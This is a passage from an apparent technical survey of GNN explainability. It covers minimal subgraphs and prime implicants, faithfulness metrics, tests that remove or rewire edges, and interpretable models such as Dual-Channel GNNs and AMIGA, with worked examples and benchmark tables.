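g(R) = g(G), and no smaller subgraph R′ of G has g(R′) = g(G)

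R is a prime implicant if

g(R′) = g(G) for every R′ with R ⊆ R′ ⊆ G, and no smaller part of R has this property

A graph can have several minimal subgraphs and several prime implicants.

Suppose one classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" if every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle with nodes a, b and c.

The edge a–b, with its two end nodes, is a minimal subgraph for both classifiers. It contains an edge, and each of its nodes has an edge. A single node isn't enough because it has no edge.

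For "some edge exists", a–b is also a prime implicant, because adding nodes or edges can't remove that edge. It isn't one for "every node has an edge", because adding c without its edges leaves c isolated and changes the label to "no". A prime implicant for this rule needs two edges, such as a–b and b–c. These reach all three nodes, so adding the third edge doesn't change the label.

### Different rules with the same minimal subgraphs

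Azzolin and colleagues set a weak requirement that explanations should convey something about the classifier beyond the label. Two different classifiers should therefore have different explanations for at least one graph to which they give the same label.

Minimal subgraphs can fail even this test. Whenever both of the triangle's classifiers output "yes" for a graph, every edge in the graph is a minimal subgraph for both. Whenever both output "no", each node on its own is a minimal subgraph for both. Pooling the minimal subgraphs from all these graphs doesn't help, because the pooled sets are also the same for both classifiers.

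Minimal subgraphs can also be strange explanations. Suppose a graph has three nodes, a, b and c, and one edge, a–b. "Every node has an edge" is false because c has none. But a on its own, without its edge, is also an isolated node and gets the same label, so it is just as valid a minimal subgraph as c, the node one would expect an explanation to highlight.

Prime implicants do distinguish the two classifiers, as the triangle shows. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers share all their prime implicants for a label, over all graphs, they share all their minimal subgraphs for it. This is because a minimal subgraph, taken as the input graph, is a prime implicant of its own label, since nothing is left to add back and no smaller subgraph of it has the label.

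But prime implicants don't distinguish some pairs of rules, such as "at least one red node" and "exactly one red node". When both rules are true, the graph has a single red node, which is the only prime implicant for both. When both are false, the graph has no red nodes, and any single node is a prime implicant for both. Neither explanation can include the absence of a second red node, because both definitions consider only parts of the graph that exist.

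### Rules that require a motif

Minimal subgraphs work much better for rules that require a motif. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a rule uses "there exists" (∃) but not "for all" (∀), every minimal subgraph for a "yes" is also a prime implicant. If E(x, y) means that x and y share an edge, this result covers the rule "some edge exists", written ∃x ∃y E(x, y), but not "every node has an edge", written ∀x ∃y E(x, y).

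Suppose the rule is "some node has edges to three others". A minimal subgraph, meaning one of the smallest that still gets the label "yes", consists of one such node, three of its neighbours and the edges joining it to them. Adding the rest of the graph back leaves these in place, so the label stays "yes".

If the rule also requires an edge to be missing, the proof covers it only when an explanation keeps every edge between its nodes, which an edge mask doesn't have to do. One such rule is "two nodes share a neighbour but have no edge between them". If a fourth node d is attached to corner c of the triangle, the rule is true of the whole graph because a and d share the neighbour c. It is also true of the edges a–b and b–c alone, but adding a–c completes the triangle and makes the rule false.

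This theorem is probably the best theoretical support for explaining predictions with subgraphs. Chemists look for substructures that make a molecule toxic, and many explainers assume a task like this.

However, it doesn't fully support topology-only explanations, because a motif can include features, such as the elements in a nitro group. The definitions allow a subgraph to keep some of a node's features and drop others. For the rule "contains a nitrogen", the minimal subgraph of nitrobenzene is one atom with one feature. An edge explainer has to return at least one bond, and therefore a second atom.

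It is also unclear how often real labels depend on motifs. *GnnXemplar* (2025), which explains classes by comparing nodes with representative examples, describes common subgraph patterns for each class as rare in complex real-world graphs. It offers this as the main reason competing methods did poorly in its tests, so the evidence is indirect.

### Sufficient subgraphs with zero necessity

In the earlier example, a single edge is sufficient for "some edge exists" but has zero necessity if the graph has other edges. Azzolin and colleagues show more generally that an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and that its necessity is above zero exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant in the graph. This overlap is needed because a prime implicant that remains intact preserves the label, whatever else one deletes.

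Suppose a GNN flags every molecule that contains a nitro group. Dinitrobenzene has two. Either one is a correct and minimal explanation, but deleting it leaves the other, so the label stays the same. A necessary explanation, one whose deletion changes the label, has to include at least part of each group.

Azzolin and colleagues compute necessity as 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the share of deletions within the explanation that change the label. The table shows the results for the triangle if a test covers every possible set of deletions once and leaves the nodes in place.

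| Explanation | Necessity for "some edge exists" | Necessity for "every node has an edge" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One edge | 0 | 0 |
| Two edges | 0 | 0.28 |
| All three edges | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The whole triangle has the highest necessity for both rules and is perfectly sufficient, so it gets the best combined score even though it doesn't single anything out.

### What the theory assumes about trained models

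The link between minimal subgraphs and real models comes from a theorem about self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor q selects a subgraph and a classifier f predicts from it. A typical training objective is

prediction loss + λ · |q(G)| / |E|

where the second term is a penalty on the share of edges that q keeps. If every prediction is already correct, the only way to lower the total is to shrink the subgraph. The total is therefore lowest exactly when q returns minimal subgraphs.

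The proof assumes that the model predicts every label correctly, that q gives each edge one of two extreme scores, and that the classifier f gives the true label for any graph, including a fragment. Real models fall short of this ideal. In Azzolin and colleagues' tests, self-explainable GNNs labelled only about 79% of the molecules in MUTAG correctly. The theorem also covers only two common families of training objectives.

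*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an important failure that the assumption about f rules out. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor could count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The classifier would only need to recognize green and violet. Every prediction would be correct, but every explanation would be a single node that is irrelevant to the task.

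They found that ordinary training can produce such explanations. To detect them, they add various parts of the graph back to an explanation and check whether the prediction changes. This test is close to the definition of a prime implicant. One change shows that the explanation isn't a prime implicant, but a limited number of trials can't prove that it is.

Azzolin and colleagues expect the 2025 analysis to also apply to many explainers of already trained models, since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction too, but they don't prove it. In GraphMask's edge-counting test, GNNExplainer kept only a fraction of the edges the GNN had to count, which supports their expectation.

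But GNNExplainer's best mask can differ from the minimal subgraph. In the original example of a node with three neighbours, the node's own value of 1 already gives the positive label, so the minimal subgraph is that node alone. With a size penalty of 0.05, GNNExplainer's best mask still keeps the first edge because that edge makes the positive label more probable.

### Majorities and counts

A subgraph is poorly suited to explaining a prediction that depends on a majority. One of Azzolin and colleagues' synthetic tasks is to predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. If a graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, a single red node is a minimal subgraph that gives the same prediction, since one red and no blue is also a red majority. That subgraph would be the same if the graph had 300 red nodes or if the rule were "contains a red node".

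A prime implicant has to withstand the return of all 20 blue nodes, so it consists of any 20 of the red ones. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose them, and none explains the prediction as well as "30 red, 20 blue". (For such cases, Azzolin and colleagues propose a model that combines a subgraph with a simple rule about features.)

A subgraph can sometimes explain a prediction that depends on a count. If the rule is "at least three stars", highlighting three stars is enough. Highlighting two stars does not fully explain a prediction based on "exactly two stars", because that rule also requires that there be no third.

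Counting can also cause problems in practice. In the Stars benchmark, Longa and colleagues attached one to four star-shaped motifs to random graphs and trained GNNs to classify each graph as having one, two, or "three or four" stars. When given only the stars, every GNN predicted "three or four", even for a single star.

The annotated explanation therefore wasn't sufficient for these models, although a person would consider it correct. Longa and colleagues suggest that the reason is its size. Counting requires a readout that sums the node vectors, so the result depends on the size of the graph, and an explanation is much smaller than the training graphs.

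### Absences

A GNN can also predict a class because it finds no evidence for the others, as in the earlier example with motifs A and B. Longa and colleagues call this "laziness". In their Grid-House benchmark, graphs in class 1 contain both a 3 × 3 grid and a house, while graphs in class 0 contain only one of them. For class 1, explanations with high plausibility (a close match to the annotation) also tended to have high fidelity (the combined score for sufficiency and necessity). For class 0, nearly all the explanations with high plausibility had low fidelity, and vice versa.

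We would expect this if the GNNs detect the combination of a grid and a house and predict class 0 otherwise. The prediction for a graph with only a house would then depend on the absence of a grid.

Something similar happened on House-Color, where the classes differ only in the colour of one house. Each pairing of a GNN with an explainer scored well on at most one class, and that class varied between pairings. Longa and colleagues take this as a sign that some GNNs learned to detect the blue house, others the green one, and none both.

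On the Infection benchmark, one class consists of nodes at least three steps away from any infected node. Longa and colleagues annotate these predictions with every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, because the GNN has to check all of them to rule out an infection. Under the formal definitions, however, the healthy node alone is both a minimal subgraph and a prime implicant, since the graph contains no nearby infected node to add back. The annotation better describes what the GNN has to do, but a drawing of it still wouldn't show that the important fact is the absence of an infection.

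### Degree and centrality

Longa and colleagues give the example of someone who buys an item because it is trending. The reason is the high degree (number of edges) of the item's node, not the particular subgraph around it.

Recommendation models can easily use this information. According to *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025), nearly every modern GNN for recommendation multiplies each message by 1/√(user's degree × item's degree). For a user with 25 purchases and an item with 10,000 buyers, this factor is 0.002.

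Suppose a GNN recommends every item with at least 1,000 buyers. The theorem about motifs applies, so for an item with 10,000 purchases, any 1,000 of them form both a minimal subgraph and a prime implicant. Such an explanation would be too long to read, and the choice of purchases would be arbitrary.

If an explainer showed only ten purchases, a reader might conclude that the tastes of those ten buyers mattered. The result would also depend on how the explainer removed the other purchases. Message suppression leaves the factor at 0.002, so the remaining messages are still scaled for an item with 10,000 buyers. Structural deletion makes the item unpopular because it leaves it with only ten buyers, which raises the factor to 1/√(25 × 10) ≈ 0.063.

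Longa and colleagues' other example is a street that is congested because it is the only connection between two parts of a city. The street has high betweenness centrality, meaning that many of the shortest routes between other places run through it. If one part has 50 junctions and the other has 80, all 4,000 pairs of junctions on opposite sides depend on this street. Highlighting the street shows where the congestion is, but it doesn't show that there is no other connection, which is the reason for the congestion.

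### The cost of complete explanations

Azzolin and colleagues argue that explainers should not always look for prime implicants, or for explanations that are both sufficient and necessary, because such explanations can be very large. For "every node has an edge", a prime implicant is an edge cover, a set of edges that reaches every node. Each edge reaches only two nodes, so an edge cover of a graph with 1,000 nodes has at least 500 edges. For "some edge exists", the most faithful explanation is the entire graph.

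Sufficient explanations can also take too long to find. If an explanation leaves out 20 of a molecule's 30 bonds, checking that one candidate directly means trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to add bonds back. Smarter methods can sometimes avoid this. The difficulty isn't specific to graphs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that one version of the search for a smallest sufficient explanation of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

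Finding the smallest subgraph that preserves the label can be hard, but checking that a subgraph preserves it takes only one run of the GNN. Minimal subgraphs are therefore a sensible target when the label depends on a motif. If the label depends on a majority or a degree, a number or a short sentence usually explains the prediction better than any subgraph.

### Is the whole house the reason?

Even for a motif, the planted pattern may be larger than necessary. Himmelhuber et al. tested this on BA-Shapes. They trained a three-layer GCN to label nodes as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. They then gave it different parts of the graph and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions.

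| The GCN receives | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within the GCN's reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node itself | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house was clearly the best of the three for bottom nodes. For top nodes it was barely better than the node alone, and for shoulder nodes it was slightly worse than the full surroundings.

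The triangle and the square inside the house did about as well as the whole house on left shoulder nodes, so the house wasn't a minimal subgraph for many of these predictions. This doesn't show that the triangle is a prime implicant, because the test didn't add other parts of the graph back. The square's similar results suggest that the GCN could recognize a shoulder in more than one way.

Himmelhuber et al. propose testing several motifs on the trained GNN and using the one with the best combination of accuracy and entropy as the annotation. This would make annotations more compact but favour sufficient patterns without testing whether they are necessary.

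Longa and colleagues' results on the same benchmark suggest the opposite. Many explanations closely matched the house but had low sufficiency, which Longa and colleagues interpret as a sign that the GNNs need the entire motif, so losing a few parts spoils the prediction. Himmelhuber et al.'s evidence is more direct because they gave the smaller motifs to the GCN, but it comes from a single type of GNN.

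Other planted motifs have the same problem. In Longa and colleagues' Grid benchmark, the annotation is a 3 × 3 grid, but the random graphs around it contain no squares, so a GNN can classify every graph correctly by detecting one square.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) presents a method for generating graphs that a GNN assigns to a given class, and reports a GNN that took such a shortcut. The graphs generated for a motif called House-X didn't match the real motif. To find out why, the researchers tested the GNN on graphs with eight similar but incorrect motifs, and it classified a large share of them as House-X.

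## Tests of whether features or structure drive predictions

Before asking which edges matter to a prediction, one can test whether edges matter at all. The simplest way is to train a model without the edges, or with scrambled features, and measure how much accuracy it loses. We learn much more about the dataset from such tests than about a GNN that is already trained.

### Training without edges

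Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, trained the same GNN twice on the same data, once with the edges and once without. Leaving out a constant, each layer computes

hᵥ′ = φ( W₁hᵥ + W₂ Σ hᵤ )

where the sum runs over v's neighbours and φ is a fixed function. A GNN with W₂ = 0 ignores the edges, so training with edges could in principle always reach the solution that training without them finds. If the GNN with edges does worse, it used them when ignoring them would have been better. A GCN can't switch its edges off like this, because it applies the same weights to a node's own vector and to its neighbours' vectors.

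In a synthetic task, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. The GNN reached 97.5% accuracy without edges and 94.5% with them.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also compared an edge-free model with four GNNs on 11 real datasets. These are six of them:

| Dataset | Without edges | Four GNNs with edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enzymes | 64.2 | 58.2 to 60.9 |
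| D&D (proteins) | 77.5 | 70.6 to 74.5 |
| Proteins | 74.1 | 72.2 to 73.9 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 72.8 | 76.5 to 80.5 |
| mol-hiv (molecules) | 69.5 | 77.0 to 80.5 |
| Reddit-B (online discussions) | 80.9 | 83.2 to 90.6 |

The scores are accuracies, except for mol-hiv, where they are AUCs. Edges clearly help on both molecule datasets and hurt on Enzymes. The difference on Proteins is small compared with the variation between runs, but it fits the earlier finding that a GNN made of decision trees could classify these graphs by counting nodes.

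Graph structure may be informative even when an edge-free model outperforms a GNN. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between nodes with few neighbours, marked them as artificial, and retrained the GNNs. Every GNN then performed better on every dataset. On Proteins, one GNN rose from 73.9% to 76.7%, above the edge-free model's 74.1%. The original edges may therefore contain useful information that the GNNs had not used, although the added edges also gave the GNNs new routes for passing features between nodes.

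### Using edges that don't affect the label

Even when a label has nothing to do with structure, a GNN may still learn to use the edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues analysed a one-layer linear GNN, whose score for a graph is

w₁ · Σ xᵢ + w₂ · Σ deg(i) xᵢ

where deg(i) is node i's number of neighbours. Suppose the true label depends only on the sum of the features, and every node in the training graphs has r neighbours. They prove that gradient descent then leads to w₂ = r·w₁. The GNN puts more weight on the edges than on the nodes' own features, though it needed no edges at all.

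With r = 5, the GNN weights each node's features in proportion to 1 + 5·deg(i). This weight is 26 for every node in the training graphs, so it doesn't affect the label there. In a star whose centre has ten neighbours, the centre has weight 51 and each outer node has weight 6. If the centre has value −1 and each outer node has value 0.5, the true sum is 4, which is positive, but the GNN computes −51 + 10 · 6 · 0.5 = −21 and predicts the wrong class.

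In their experiment, a GNN trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was 100% accurate when every node had 10 or 15 neighbours, but only 75.9% accurate on star graphs. An explainer that gave the star's edges high scores would correctly describe this GNN, even though the edges are irrelevant to the true label.

### Replacing the edges or the features

Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, extended this kind of test to both inputs. For each of 13 datasets they trained GNNs on the original data and on five altered versions:

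- no edges
- an edge between every pair of nodes
- random edges
- random features
- a unique tag for each node in place of its features

They tuned a GAT, a GCN and a GIN on each version and ran the best of the three 100 times. They counted the structure as informative if the original data gave significantly better results than all three versions with altered edges, and judged the features in the same way using the other two versions.

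Only three datasets, NCI1, MolHIV (the same data as mol-hiv) and COLLAB, passed on both counts. Five passed on neither. The results for six datasets from chemistry and biology were:

| Dataset | Structure | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCI1 | informative | informative |
| MolHIV | informative | informative |
| Enzymes | uninformative | informative |
| MUTAG | depends on the measure | uninformative |
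| AIDS | uninformative | uninformative |
| Proteins | uninformative | uninformative |

Replacing MUTAG's atom types with arbitrary tags didn't significantly reduce performance, which is awkward because many researchers test explainers on this dataset. However, "uninformative" here means only that GNNs don't need the original information. If atom types and bonds carry the same information, removing either one won't reduce performance.

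Coupette and colleagues therefore added a measure of overlap that doesn't use labels. For each graph, they compute the distance between every two nodes in the graph and the distance between their features. They rescale both sets of distances to a maximum of 1 and average the absolute differences between them. A result near 0 means that the features largely repeat the information in the connections.

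Based on both measures, they recommend keeping NCI1 and MolHIV as benchmarks and retiring Enzymes and Proteins. For MUTAG and AIDS, they recommend better-matched tasks, because the graphs are varied enough but the current labels don't require that variety.

### Shuffling features and rewiring edges

Shuffling features among nodes breaks the link between features and labels. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) applies this test to synthetic graphs. With informative features, all the models were almost perfectly accurate, including an ordinary neural network that received no edges. After shuffling, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to chance, while the GNNs' accuracy stayed fairly stable. The GNNs could therefore use structure when the features were no longer informative, but this doesn't show that they used it before shuffling, when the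 features alone were enough.

*Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) replaces word features with random noise and also compares a GCN with logistic regression on the features alone. It attributes any gap between the two models to graph structure, but the gap could also come from nonlinear combinations of features, which a GCN can learn and logistic regression can't. The same GCN without edges would be a better baseline.

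Random edges have a similar problem, since they usually change how many neighbours each node has as well as which ones. *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) keeps each node's number of neighbours the same by swapping the ends of pairs of edges, so that a–b and c–d become a–d and c–b.

On one dataset of electricity use, with a 30-hour forecasting window, this rewiring removed 52% of the benefit of having edges. With a 10-day window, it removed 93%. The rest of the benefit didn't depend on having the right neighbours. On another dataset, rewiring removed more than the entire benefit with an 11-day window, but with a 60-day window the rewired graph did better than the real one. So whether the real connections matter can depend on the forecasting window, even on one dataset. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey,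 recommends controls of this kind for any method that improves a GNN by changing its edges.

Randomly rewired edges can even lead to better predictions than no edges. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) studies fraud detection in Bitcoin transactions. A GNN had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.290 with the real edges and 0.380 with rewired ones, while a network without edges scored 0.316.

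The paper suggests that fraudulent transactions mostly connect to legitimate ones, so message passing makes them look legitimate. It also notes that the features already include 71 summaries of each node's neighbourhood, so the network without edges doesn't test the features alone.

Rewiring can also change the features a model receives. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) tests a method that uses a language model to combine a paper's text with the texts of its neighbours. On Citeseer, a citation network, accuracy was 74.83% with the real neighbours, 74.35% with no neighbours and 73.11% with neighbours from unrelated parts of the network. The real neighbours therefore added only about half a percentage point. The drop with unrelated neighbours shows that the method uses what it receives from neighbours, but unrelated neighbours also bring unrelated text, so the test doesn't separate the effect of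 the connections from the effect of the text.

### From a dataset to one trained GNN

Nearly all these tests train a new model on the altered data, and the new model may not work like the original. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset has a nitro group, and no other molecule contains nitrogen or an atom bonded to two atoms that have no other bonds. A GNN trained without edges can classify every molecule correctly by detecting the nitrogen, and one trained without features can do the same by detecting the branching pattern. Neither result shows which clue a GNN uses when it has both.

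Scrambling the input of a trained GNN does test that GNN, but, as with masks, the GNN may respond unpredictably to graphs unlike those in its training data. A drop in average accuracy also doesn't show what any one prediction depended on, since a GNN might classify some molecules by their atoms and others by their rings.

Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, made an early attempt to test whether features or structure drive a trained GNN's predictions by using explanations instead of retraining. They computed an important subgraph and a list of feature scores for each node, then checked whether these were more similar for nodes of the same class than for nodes of different classes. They conclude that topology is the key factor if this holds only for the subgraphs, and that features are the key factor if it holds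 only for the feature scores.

The method gave the right answer on two synthetic datasets, one where labels depended on house motifs and one where they depended on a feature. On PubMed, a network of papers about diabetes, it suggested that features drive the predictions. The average difference between two important subgraphs, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other, was 2.00 within a class and 1.99 between classes.

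This comparison covers only the subgraphs' shapes and edge weights. Li and Saúde also observed that the correctly classified papers were connected to papers of the same class. The GNN's predictions may therefore have depended on which papers were connected, even if the connections formed no characteristic shape, so "features are the key factor" doesn't mean the edges were unimportant.

### Dual-Channel GNNs

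Another approach is to build a model that keeps different kinds of evidence apart from the start. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Dual-Channel GNN:

g(G) = aggr( g₁(G), g₂(G) )

The subgraph channel g₁ is a self-explainable GNN. The rule channel g₂ adds up the features of all the nodes and applies a linear rule:

g₂(G) = σ( W Σ xᵤ )

For nitrobenzene, the sum is (6, 1, 2) because the molecule has six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens. The rule channel can learn rules such as "at least one nitrogen" or "more carbons than oxygens", but it has no information about bonds.

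The function aggr is a small neural network that combines the two channels' outputs, with a penalty on using a channel unnecessarily. Training gradually pushes each channel's output towards 0 or 1, because otherwise aggr could use the exact size of an output as extra information, which would make the rule misleading.

Azzolin and colleagues tested the design on three synthetic tasks where they knew which channel the model should use. After training, they set each channel's output to zero in turn. The table gives the accuracies for a version whose subgraph channel is GSAT, an existing self-explainable GNN:

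| Task | Channel used | Full model | Without subgraph channel | Without rule channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are there at least as many red nodes as blue? | rule | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Which of three motifs is present? | subgraph | 93% | 34% | 93% |
| Are there a cycle and at least two red nodes? | both | 100% | 50% | 60% |

Guessing would give accuracies of about 50%, 33% and 50%. Removing a channel the model did not use left accuracy unchanged, and removing one it relied on reduced accuracy to chance or close to it. Unlike retraining, removing a channel tests the trained model itself, because the rest of the model stays the same.

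The rules were also readable. In the colour-majority task, the weights for red and blue were equal and opposite, which gives "red ≥ blue". In the mixed task, a version with a different subgraph channel, SMGNN, learned an average threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which means at least two, since counts are whole numbers. Without the step that pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, the average threshold was 0.17, which would mean at least one.

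On its own, SMGNN gave high scores to the cycle in the mixed task but didn't highlight the red nodes. When the rule channel did the counting instead, SMGNN's high scores were more concentrated on the cycle. The combined model also generalized better to graphs larger than the training maximum of 80 nodes. On graphs of 250 nodes, it was 93% accurate, compared with 55% for SMGNN alone.

On the motif task, SMGNN correctly relied on the subgraph channel, but its edge scores didn't show which edges mattered. Randomly shuffling those scores left its explanations just as faithful, with or without the rule channel.

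### Channels chosen on real data

On real datasets nobody knows the right channel in advance. Using GSAT again, the results were:

| Dataset | Task | Channel used | GSAT alone | Dual-Channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDS | activity against HIV | rule | 97 (F1) | 99 |
| MUTAG | mutagenicity | subgraph | 79 (accuracy) | 79 |
| BBBP | crossing the blood–brain barrier | subgraph, in 9 of 10 runs | 66 (AUC) | 65 |
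| Graph-SST2 | sentiment of a sentence | rule | 86 (accuracy) | 87 |

The MUTAG result suggests that a weighted count of atoms adds little to what GSAT can already do. It doesn't show that atom types are irrelevant, because GSAT also takes them as input.

The result for the AIDS dataset is more informative. Azzolin and colleagues gave every node an extra feature equal to 1, so that its sum over a molecule is the number of atoms, and they penalized complicated rules heavily. The rule channel then relied mainly on the atom count. When it was combined with GSAT, the rule was that molecules with up to about 13 atoms belong to the positive class, and the combined model scored 99. GSAT alone scored 70 under the same penalties.

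A rule about size would also help explain why Coupette and colleagues found neither structure nor features informative on AIDS. All five of their alterations keep every node, so the number of atoms doesn't change. Whether structure or features drive predictions is the wrong question for such a dataset, and highlighting some of a molecule's bonds can't show that the molecule is small.

With GISST as the subgraph channel, the choice of channel also varied between training runs on AIDS and Graph-SST2, without any loss of performance. Models with the same design and training task can therefore reach similar accuracy for different reasons.

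### Feature–structure interaction

Sometimes the effect of a feature depends on the structure around it. In the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, cutting the first neighbour's edge lowers the logit by 3, and so does setting that neighbour's value to zero. Doing both still lowers it by only 3. Neither the edge nor the value has any effect without the other, so the whole contribution comes from their interaction.

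The rule channel of a Dual-Channel GNN has no edges, so the subgraph channel has to capture any interaction between a feature and its surroundings, along with everything else that channel captures.

Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, give interactions a term of their own. Their model, AMIGA, computes a contribution for each node v and adds them up:

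zᵥ = F(xᵥ) + S(cᵥ) + A(xᵥ) · B(cᵥ)

s(G) = β₀ + Σ zᵥ

Here xᵥ holds the node's features and cᵥ describes how often the node occurs in each of several motifs. β₀ is a constant bias, F is the feature term, S is the structure term, and the product of A and B is the interaction term. Each of the four functions is a sum of simpler functions of a single feature or motif, which a person can plot and inspect.

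AMIGA finds its motifs before training. It counts all 29 connected shapes with three to five nodes in the training graphs and in 500 rewired copies that preserve each node's number of neighbours. It keeps the shapes significantly more common in the real graphs. For Mutagenicity, a larger dataset than MUTAG, it kept four shapes.

### Why the terms need a reference point

A product doesn't separate the terms by itself. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example

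(3 + x)(2 + u) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu

where x is a feature and u describes structure. The product contains a constant, a feature effect, a structure effect and an interaction. AMIGA shifts F, S, A and B so that each has an average of zero over the training data, with every graph counting equally. They prove that this makes the division into the three terms unique.

However, the division is unique only for that choice of average. Suppose an atom contributes −1 to the score if it is bromine and part of a certain motif, and 0 otherwise. The whole −1 is an interaction when measured from "not bromine and not in the motif". If half of all atoms are bromine and half are in the motif, the same −1 measured from those averages splits into −0.25 each for the constant, the feature, the structure and the interaction. The prediction is the same in both cases, so "the interaction contributed −0.25" is meaningful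 only relative to a reference, much as a feature mask depends on its baseline value.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether AMIGA can recover known effects by generating 2,000 random graphs whose target combined a feature effect, an effect of three-node paths and an interaction between another feature and triangles. AMIGA learned all three from the graphs' total scores, with typical errors per node of 0.088, 0.037 and 0.065 for effects that could each be as large as 3. The test favoured AMIGA because the target had the same form as the model and the researchers supplied the two motifs.

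### A molecule from Mutagenicity

For one molecule with three bromine atoms, AMIGA's score builds up like this:

| Term | Contribution | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Features | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Structure | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Interaction | −2.25 | −2.16 |

In this version of the dataset, the positive class is *non-mutagenic*, so a score of −2.16 means a probability of about 90% that the molecule is mutagenic.

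The interaction determines the prediction. Without it, the score would be 0.09, just on the non-mutagenic side. The three bromines account for −1.92 of the interaction's −2.25, each contributing −0.64 through its combination with one motif. By contrast, the molecule's nitrogen contributes −0.40 through its atom type alone.

In AMIGA, frequent participation in that motif lowers the score further for bromine, iodine and sulfur but raises it for fluorine. An edge mask could highlight the motif's bonds, but it wouldn't show that the effect depends on the element. A feature mask shared by all atoms could highlight bromine, but it wouldn't show that bromine's position matters. Even showing both masks side by side wouldn't reveal that the two effects depend on each other.

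These numbers describe exactly how AMIGA computed its score, but they don't predict what would happen if someone changed the molecule. Removing a bromine would also change how often the neighbouring atoms occur in each motif, and therefore their contributions.

### How often interactions matter

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also trained versions of AMIGA without some of the terms. The numbers for the two BA-Reg datasets are average errors, so lower is better. The numbers for the other datasets are AUCs in percent, so higher is better.

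| Dataset | Features only | Features and structure | Features and interaction | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-Reg 1 | 449.5 | 462.4 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| BA-Reg 2 | 5.15 | 0.010 | 5.15 | 0.009 |
| Mutagenicity | 75.5 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| NCI1 | 64.2 | 75.8 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| PROTEINS | 64.9 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 73.3 |

The target in BA-Reg 1 is the sum of the features inside a planted house, so predicting it requires knowing which nodes are in the house and what their values are. Adding structure as a separate term does not help, but adding the interaction nearly solves the task. The target in BA-Reg 2 is the number of houses, and the structure term is enough to predict it.

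On Mutagenicity, structure and interaction each help prediction, and they help more together. This is decent evidence that combinations of atoms and motifs are useful for prediction on this dataset, but the test has the same limitation as the other retraining tests, because each version is a different model.

On PROTEINS, whether structure helps depends on the model. It clearly helps AMIGA, but in Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' tests, ordinary GNNs that used edges did no better than an edge-free model. This is probably because AMIGA's feature term only adds up separate effects, which leaves more for structure to explain, while the edge-free model can combine features in more complicated ways.

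### The cost in performance

AMIGA is easier to interpret than an ordinary GNN, but usually predicts less well on real data:

| Dataset | Measure | GCN | GIN | AMIGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutagenicity | AUC, higher is better | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 | AUC | 0.840 | 0.868 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | AUC | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.733 |
| PTC-MR | AUC | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.574 |
| Crippen | error, lower is better | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
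| QM9, polarizability | error | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3.35 |

AMIGA does modestly worse than the GIN on Mutagenicity, by 0.04. For the polarizability of molecules in QM9, its error is more than seven times the GIN's. PTC-MR is an exception, but all three models are close to chance there. AMIGA does much better than both GNNs on the two BA-Reg datasets, whose targets depend on the kind of small motifs it counts.

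Where the GIN predicts better than AMIGA, it must be doing something AMIGA doesn't, so knowing how AMIGA makes its predictions can't fully explain the GIN's. Equal performance wouldn't show that the two models work the same way either, as the Dual-Channel models that switched channels between training runs demonstrate. Examining a separable model explains that model's predictions and can at most suggest what another model might be doing.

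Replacing the three bromines with fluorines, without changing the bonds, would test this suggestion. If the GIN also relies on bromine in that particular position, the replacement should lower its predicted mutagenicity. Moving the bromines to other positions would then show whether the GIN responds to their position or only to their number.

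## How the choice of mask affects faithfulness scores

Suppose one GNN flags any molecule that contains a nitrogen. Another flags any molecule with a fork, meaning an atom that has at least two neighbours with no other bonds. Both flag nitrobenzene, and an edge mask that keeps the nitro group gets perfect scores with both:

| Change to nitrobenzene | Nitrogen detector | Fork detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
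| Keep only the nitro group | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| Remove the nitro group's atoms | not mutagenic | not mutagenic |
| Delete the group's bonds but keep its atoms | mutagenic | not mutagenic |
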